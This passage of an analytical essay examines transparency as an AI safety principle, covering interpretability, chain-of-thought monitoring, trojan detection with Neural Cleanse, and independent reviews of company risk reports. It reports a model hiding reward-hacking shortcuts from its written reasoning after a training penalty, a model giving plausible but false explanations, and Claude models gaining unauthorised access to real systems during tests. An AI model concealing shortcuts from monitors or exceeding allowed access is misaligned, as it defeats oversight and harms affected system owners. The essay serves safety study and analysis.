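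Some leading researchers in the field have since lowered their ambitions. Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead" and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team moved from full reverse-engineering to work it can test on current models, using measurable tasks that stand in for important safety problems. These tasks give the field the metrics it lacked in 2022, and the shift brings Nanda closer to Hendrycks than the title of the 2025 essay suggests.

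*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a personal essay, criticizes the change. It argues that researchers will keep whatever beats simpler methods on a benchmark, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. Its example is a type of tool that translates a network's activations into sentences. Such a tool can report thoughts that aren't in the activations, and users can't trace which part of the activations led to a given sentence. Researchers still seem far from passing B.4's test, which is to predict what a model will do without running it.

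### Reading what models write

The most accessible evidence about how current models reach their answers is their chain of thought, the reasoning that many of them write out before answering. B.4 is about a model's inner workings, and this text is part of its output, but it still fits the design principle because it can help people understand and reason about a system. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls it "a boon for AI safety researchers", with the main reservation that models don't always write down their actual reasoning.

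Hendrycks's textbook describes a case in which researchers trained a language model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always (a), and the model learned to choose (a) every time. When they gave it questions with other correct answers and asked for explanations, it produced plausible arguments for (a) and did not mention the pattern in its training. Anyone who relied on the explanations would have misunderstood why the model chose (a).

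Training can also make written reasoning less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning at Google. A shortcut here is a way of scoring well without doing the task as intended. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

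Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26% during training. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

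If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that went unmentioned rose roughly fourfold, from about 11 to 46 (36.4% of 126). Someone who monitored the model by counting references to shortcuts would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. Reading the reasoning was still worthwhile because most shortcuts appeared in it, but the amount of discussion had become a misleading measure of the behaviour.

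If developers use written reasoning to decide what to punish in training, they may teach the model to leave out the evidence they need, which complicates the premise that operators will use what they learn. Google therefore doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The policy protects a useful source of information, but it requires developers to tolerate reasoning they dislike.

Even without such a penalty, some models may be able to control what they write. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scores higher on a benchmark of this ability than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not yet exist. In B.4, Hendrycks and Mazeika hoped transparency tools would reveal unanticipated capabilities like this one, but researchers found it by testing the model.

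## Transparency in the paper's sociotechnical view of AI risk

Hendrycks and Mazeika treat safety as an emergent property of a sociotechnical system, meaning that it belongs to the whole system of people, organisations, rules and machines rather than to any one part. Transparency is one of many factors that affect the whole, and its value depends on the others, since even people who understood a model perfectly could use it carelessly.

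### The case against root causes

Traditional accident analysis starts with the failure and works backwards to the "root cause" that set off the chain of events. Hendrycks and Mazeika object that this assumes linear causation, in which A causes B and B causes C. It misses feedback loops and accidents with several causes, none of which would have been enough alone. Suppose operators ignore an alarm because it is often false, and their managers respond by adding more alarms. The operators now get more false alarms, so they ignore more of them. Asking how each factor contributes is more useful than asking which one came first.

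Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents that the sociotechnical view helps explain. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. A misconfiguration that connected the tests to the open internet was one of several causes. The models' instructions also said that they were in a simulation without internet access. They ran without the safeguards of the released versions, which is standard in such tests, and Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Correcting the misconfiguration would have prevented all four incidents, but it wouldn't stop a model from acting recklessly the next time somebody wrongly tells it that it is in a simulation.

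Hendrycks and Mazeika give research credit for improving "diffuse" factors, which change the chance of many accidents without directly causing any one of them, as well as for preventing specific failures. Much useful work would not qualify if researchers had to show that it prevents a specific failure. Diffuse factors include safety culture, the cost of safety features, the safety team's budget and competitive pressure to cut corners. They also include the safe design principles, which "can diffusely improve safety in numerous respects". On this view, a transparency tool can be worth building even if researchers cannot identify a specific accident it will prevent.

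This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses indirect research altogether. But it shows only that such research can help, and someone could make the same argument for a useless tool.

### Who needs to understand what?

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate their view with a diagram of the control structure around a system in operation, adapted from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*. In Leveson's version, control passes down through laws from legislatures, standards from regulators, safety policies from managers and commands from operators. Information comes back up through sensor readings, problem reports, audits and accident investigations. Everyone in the structure is a controller in Leveson's sense and needs an accurate model of whatever they control, so a regulator needs incident reports much as an operator needs gauges.

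The 2022 paper also divides AI risks into three levels. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't discuss who needs to understand what at each level, but the four cybersecurity incidents suggest some answers.

AI system risks concern whether an individual system can operate safely. Here, researchers needed to know why the models had discounted the evidence that their targets were real, which interpretability research might help explain.

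Operational risks, such as alarm fatigue and model theft, concern whether an organisation can run a system safely. The testers needed to know that the models could reach the internet. They might have learned this from a simple network check, but would not have learned it from a complete explanation of the models' neurons.

Institutional and societal risks concern whether institutions and society deal with AI in an informed and prudent way. The owners of the affected systems needed to know about the intrusions, and other developers needed to know that tests like these could go wrong. Anthropic notified the owners and published its findings. The transparency research in the 2022 paper mainly helps with AI system risks.

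### Transparency on the x-risk sheet

The x-risk sheet has 15 questions that researchers can answer about their own papers. In question 2, they name the hazards or failure modes that their work directly affects, and in question 3, they name the diffuse factors it affects. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest more than 30 possible answers to question 3, including all seven safe design principles.

This list includes audits, incident reports, documentation and whistleblowers separately from transparency. All four can tell managers, regulators or the public what an organisation is doing, so "transparency" here seems to mean something narrower, such as understanding the AI system itself. However, the list doesn't define its terms, and the items overlap, since good documentation also helps people understand a model.

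Only one of the five completed sheets that Hendrycks and Mazeika provide as examples names transparency. Another arguably should, because it covers a method for training anomaly detectors, which they say give operators "a way to understand the true state of the system". This is very close to transparency as a design principle, but their answer to question 3 is "increasing situational awareness". Researchers who used the sheets to find work on transparency would miss some of it.

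### The Neural Cleanse example

The sheet that does name transparency is for *Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 paper by Bolun Wang and colleagues on finding trojans in neural networks. For example, an attacker might train an image classifier to read any road sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign. The classifier works normally on signs without the sticker, so ordinary tests don't reveal the trojan.

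Neural Cleanse searches for the trigger. For each answer the classifier can give, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that answer to almost any image. It does this by minimising the sum of the classifier's error in producing the chosen answer and the size of the patch multiplied by a weight. Most answers need a large patch, because it has to overwrite much of the picture. If one answer needs a far smaller patch than the rest, the classifier probably contains a trojan that leads to that answer. Engineers can then add the patch to correctly labelled images and retrain the classifier to ignore it.

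The method needs only a small set of clean examples, and it worked across five research datasets. Because the patches it finds don't look like the original triggers, engineers learn that the classifier has a trojan and which answer the trojan produces, but not which sticker a road inspector should look for. The patches are still good enough for removing the trojan.

In question 2, Hendrycks and Mazeika credit the method with directly reducing several dangers, including hidden functionality and "treacherous turns", in which an AI system behaves well until it can escape human control. Their answer to question 3 lists inspection and preventative maintenance, better monitoring tools, transparency and safety culture, but they don't explain how the method improves transparency. The method is an easy case for their framework because it addresses a named failure mode and would count as safety research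 even without diffuse benefits. A tool that improved people's general understanding of a model would have been a harder test.

Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that trojans planted by researchers may differ greatly from any hidden behaviour that arises in advanced AI. They also acknowledge that highly reliable detection might lead armed forces to trust AI more, increasing the risk of weaponisation. They reply that the incentives to weaponise AI are strong anyway, and that detection makes it harder for attackers to take control of a system. They are "fairly confident" that the work reduces existential risk overall, but they give no estimate to support this judgement.

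### Can researchers test a diffuse benefit?

Claims of diffuse benefit are hard to refute, because no single accident is evidence against a tool that isn't expected to prevent any particular one.

Hendrycks and Mazeika respond by asking for measurements of how much a method improves both a safety metric and general capabilities, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. They call an unintended gain in general capabilities a "capabilities externality". For example, more accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, so better detection may only reflect a more accurate classifier. A method improves the balance between safety and capabilities if it improves anomaly detection by more than the gain in accuracy would predict. They give evidence that this is possible.

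The two measurements work well for a tool with a specific job, such as finding trojans, but they don't test the diffuse part of the claim. A high detection rate on research datasets doesn't show that organisations with the tool have fewer accidents. General transparency tools are harder to evaluate, and Hendrycks complained in 2022 that the field lacked metrics. A more direct test would be to stage faults in an AI system and compare how quickly operators find them with and without the tool. This would still be artificial, but it could show that the tool doesn't help.

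In question 10 of the x-risk sheet, authors must also name a way their work could speed up general capabilities or the arrival of existential risks. The question is sensible, but it depends on authors being willing to criticise themselves. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered it with "N/A" for a theoretical paper on power-seeking.

### Does understanding breed overconfidence?

Another objection is that safety research makes people feel safer than they are, so they release models earlier. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept this as a concern for the future. They thought that in 2022 many companies so clearly lacked credible safety efforts that there was little to be overconfident about. This answer had become less convincing by 2026, when Anthropic was publishing long risk reports with detailed arguments for why its models were safe enough. Such arguments can persuade people even when they are weak.

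The military example shows that justified confidence can be dangerous too. Suppose a trojan detector halves the chance that an AI weapon causes a disaster, and an army responds by deploying three times as many weapons. The total risk rises by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5), even though nobody has misunderstood anything. In the paper's risk equation, the detector reduces the hazard from each weapon while the army increases exposure. This is a reason to limit deployment as well as improve tools, but it gives little reason to stay ignorant of trojans.

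### Openness by the companies that build AI

A more serious limitation is that transparency in the 2022 paper mostly means understanding AI systems, while their makers may be just as opaque. A few months earlier, Dobbe (2022) had argued in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, drawing on Leveson's work, that technical choices about a model can't make an AI system safe on their own. Designers also have to consider where people will use the system, whom it will affect, and the formal and informal institutions around it.

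Hendrycks and Mazeika would agree with most of this. They call safety culture crucial and include audits and whistleblowers among the diffuse factors. But none of their twelve research problems is about making AI developers more open, and they leave policy work outside their scope. They were writing for empirical researchers, who can't do much about how a company reports its accidents. Dobbe starts from the whole system and asks for measures at every level, while Hendrycks and Mazeika adopt the same theory but recommend mainly technical research.

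A case from October 2026 shows what this leaves out. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. The reviewers, working for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, which contained examples withheld from the public version. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and its feedback led to only minor changes.

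Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because its safeguards or training were good. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The withheld examples also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This matters to Anthropic's case because its *Risk Report* (2026) claims that catastrophic harm from known misalignment "is likely to be mitigated" and has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the right conclusion but trusted the safeguards too much.

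The public version did contain some unflattering material. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, has sections on unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and on training that put pressure on models' written reasoning, a problem similar to the one Google reported. But a company's admissions don't show the public how much it has left out.

The terms of a later assessment partly addressed this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators much more access and kept the right to redact non-public information. It redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, but METR was free to say so and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check the redacted evidence, but they know that METR's conclusions depend on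 it. Redaction was less extensive in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. There, the evaluators could say that no redacted information was important to their conclusions except where noted.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could "accelerate other AI developers". This reason is convenient for a company with competitors, but it is also a concern about capabilities externalities. The 2022 paper's framework therefore gives a reason to keep some evidence from the public, though not from a trusted evaluator. The evaluator's access can make a difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's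 early warning threshold.

Preparing to share information with outsiders can also help a company find problems it has missed. Anthropic had found three of its four cybersecurity incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Its staff discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts only when they assembled material to share with METR, and that set contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

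### Later principles for AI agents

Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, include a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents. Transparency isn't one of them by name. The closest is legibility, which means representing an agent's planning, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning in terms that people can understand. The two lists compare roughly as follows:

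| 2022 principle | Closest match among the ten principles of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | Least privilege |
| Transparency | Legibility and, in part, auditability |
| Fail-safes | Interruptibility and runtime assurance, in part |
| Loose coupling | Multi-agent stability, in part |
| Separation of duties | Human oversight, in part |
| Defense in depth | None, though it shapes the main report |
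| Redundancy | None |

Auditability and traceable identity are the other two principles from 2026 that protect people's ability to see what is happening. Auditability means authorised people can reconstruct what an agent did, and traceable identity means they can tell which agent did it and on whose behalf. Casper and Mindermann distinguish reconstructing an agent's actions from understanding them. The data recorder at Three Mile Island made the accident auditable, but the operators needed legibility while it was happening.

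Legibility is also meant for people the 2022 definition doesn't mention, including users and outsiders affected by an agent's decisions. Casper and Mindermann want developers to build interfaces that explain what an agent is doing, and the organisations that deploy it to choose which decisions are important enough to flag. They cite a commitment by a coalition of Chinese developers to alert users to critical operations as they happen, because nobody can reasonably watch every step. This should help with information overload if the developers don't flag too many operations.

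The new list is not independent confirmation of the old one, since Hendrycks was among the more than 100 contributors, and Casper and Mindermann describe the companion report's findings as exploratory. The new list's ten principles cover agents and how people run them, rather than what AI companies disclose about themselves. Disclosure comes up in the executive summary, which mentions "transparency" alongside "reporting" as something researchers need more of.
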